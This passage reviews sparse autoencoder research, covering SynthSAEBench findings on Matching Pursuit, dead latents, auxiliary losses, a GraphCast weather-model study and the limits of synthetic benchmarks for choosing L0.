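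The audit is also relevant to the L0 estimate of 200 for Gemma 2 2B, which relied on sparse probing. On the synthetic data, probes with 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy on almost every SAE, even when its MCC was poor. Scores on tasks that combined several features followed MCC much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But a probe can have a separate threshold for each latent, so it can still be accurate when latents fire too often. Probing also doesn't use the decoder. In the audit, shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE hardly changed probing accuracy (85.7% instead of 85.8%). Good probing results at a high L0 therefore don't show that the latents fire at the right times or that their decoder directions are correct.

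### How Matching Pursuit reconstructs without finding the features

Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. They have no separate encoder. Starting from $r_0=x$, they repeatedly choose the latent whose direction best fits what is left, and subtract its contribution:

$$i_t=\arg\max_i\,(v_i\cdot r_t),\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-(v_{i_t}\cdot r_t)\,v_{i_t} .$$

The SAE takes its earlier choices into account when it picks each latent, so it does not use several latents for the same part of the input. This helps reconstruction, but the remainder $r_t$ soon consists mostly of overlaps between features and of features that have no latent. In a crowded space, some direction in the dictionary will fit this remainder by chance.

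A rough calculation shows how much an SAE can gain this way even if none of its directions match a feature. Among 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector accounts for about 1.7% of its squared length. If what remained after each step were like a new random vector, 25 steps would account for about 35% of the original squared length. In 256 dimensions, each step would account for about 5% of what remained, and 25 steps for over 70% of the original.

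Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features by placing them in 256 to 1,536 dimensions, while keeping L0 at 25. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other SAE types explained less variance. This is good evidence that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap, because they varied the overlap directly and measured feature recovery separately from reconstruction.

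Correlations between features had a similar but weaker effect. Stronger correlations increased the variance explained for every SAE type except Matryoshka, while F1 fell slightly. This fits the earlier finding that SAEs reduce their error by mixing correlated features.

### Dead latents at an L0 of 15

L1 SAEs had no problem with dead latents if the penalty rose gradually at the start of training, and Matching Pursuit SAEs never had any. The average number of dead latents over five seeds rose at an L0 of 15 in BatchTopK SAEs and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, even though both used a version of AuxK.

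An off-centre mean can't explain these dead latents, because the constant vector $b_0$ has a length of 10 while the inputs have an average length of 28, which gives an outlier severity of only about 0.4. Competition between latents is a more likely cause. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations, so a latent that does not yet match a feature well is among the first to drop out and stop learning. L1 SAEs don't rank activations this way, and in Matching Pursuit a weak latent can still be selected after the SAE has subtracted the contributions of stronger ones.

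Many of the "dead" latents did fire occasionally, but far less often than once per window. In a language model, such a latent might detect a very rare feature. Here even the rarest feature is set to occur in one input in 2,000, so a latent that fires this seldom can't be a good detector of any single feature, and reviving it would not remove a useful detector. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that these SAEs have settled into poor local minima.

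For Matryoshka SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that AuxK had the wrong target. The standard version trains all dead latents on the error of the full SAE. But a dead latent among the first 128 should help to reconstruct what those 128 miss, which is much more. They therefore gave each part of the dictionary its own auxiliary loss. For the dead latents $D_w$ that belong to part $w$ but not to a smaller part, it is

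$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},w}=s_w\,\Big\|(x-\hat x_w)-\sum_{i\in A_w(x)}\pi_i v_i\Big\|^2,\qquad s_w=\min\!\Big(\frac{|D_w|}{k_{\text{aux}}},\,1\Big),$$

where $A_w(x)$ contains up to $k_{\text{aux}}$ latents from $D_w$ with the largest pre-activations. The factor $s_w$ weakens the loss when few latents are dead. This version left fewer latents dead and improved the SAEs, particularly at low L0, but did not remove the problem at 15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the drop in Matryoshka's scores at low L0 to the remaining dead latents.

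SynthSAEBench also compares Anthropic's 2025 recipe with modified versions, a comparison Anthropic did not publish. With Anthropic's default settings, about 200 of 4,096 latents died in JumpReLU SAEs. Raising both the initial thresholds and the initial length of the latents' directions from 0.1 to 0.5 greatly reduced this number. Replacing Anthropic's pre-act loss with AuxK reduced it further and gave slightly better SAEs at every L0. The test left out one part of the recipe, the bias initialisation, which is designed for dictionaries with more than 10,000 latents.

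### Slow revival in a weather model

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* found a similar link between sparsity and dead latents in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. The December 2025 study trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast's middle layer, with dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents and $k$ from 16 to 256. All runs used AuxK and the same learning rate.

The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, especially in the wider dictionaries, and some never finished. For each width, the data needed to bring 90% of latents into use fell roughly as a power of $k$. The study used each activation vector only once, so training ended when the 40 years of weather data ran out. The study suggests that other AuxK settings might help.

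The effect of width may arise because AuxK trained at most 512 dead latents on each input. If all latents were dead, each would be trained on about 3% of inputs in a dictionary of 16,384, compared with 25% in a dictionary of 2,048. A low $k$ makes it harder for latents to stay in use after this training, because fewer are selected on each input.

The dead count may also include latents for seasonal weather. GraphCast's grid has 40,962 points, so the window of five million vectors covers only 122 snapshots of the globe, or about a month at one snapshot every six hours. If training follows the calendar, a latent that fires in only one season will count as dead for part of the year, and AuxK will start to retrain it.

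### Whether dead latents reveal a low L0

These results agree with those on attention outputs, where a higher $k$ also left far fewer latents dead. If the share of dead latents rises sharply when L0 is lowered and nothing else changes, the SAE probably has more latents than it can use at that L0. A higher L0 or a narrower dictionary would then be worth trying.

The share of dead latents is much harder to interpret on its own, because a high share can also come from an off-centre mean, too few active directions or a poor initialisation. On AlphaFold3, raising L0 would hide the problem that centring solves. Insufficient training can also leave latents dead, as it did in the weather model.

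A low share of dead latents is even weaker evidence that L0 is high enough. L1 and Matching Pursuit SAEs had no dead latents at an L0 of 15, where other SAEs had many. A better auxiliary loss also reduces the number of dead latents without changing L0. In the five-feature experiment, latents stayed in use but mixed features when L0 was only 10% too low, so mixing can start well before latents die.

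Surviving latents can still be useful when dead latents revive slowly. The weather model's best single latent for tropical cyclones, from an SAE with $k=32$ and 4,096 latents, had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

### What linear synthetic data cannot settle

*SynthSAEBench* concludes that the bottleneck is SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. The evidence only partly supports this. SAEs fail even where the hypothesis is true by construction, so their failures on language models don't refute it. But the hypothesis could still be wrong for many features in a language model, which would be a further cause of failure besides the SAEs' own flaws.

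The success of Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on the design of the data. Two thirds of the features are hierarchical, the structure Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle. The first part of their dictionary also has 128 latents, the same as the number of trees, which someone training an SAE on a language model could not know. Matryoshka SAEs also came first in a variant with deeper trees, but that variant had 128 trees as well.

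High scores may become less informative as researchers optimise for the benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how one of the benchmark's developers had Anthropic's Claude look for better SAE designs. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and soon reached 0.97, matching logistic regression, so the earlier gap was not a fundamental limit. But in the comments, the developer suspects that many of the gains are specific to this data set and plans to test the designs on data with other properties.

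The benchmark can't provide the right L0 for a language model either, because its developers chose the feature frequencies that result in 34 features per input. It also contains no features that need more than one direction, so it can't show how SAEs represent them. Such features might explain some of the dense latents in real SAEs.
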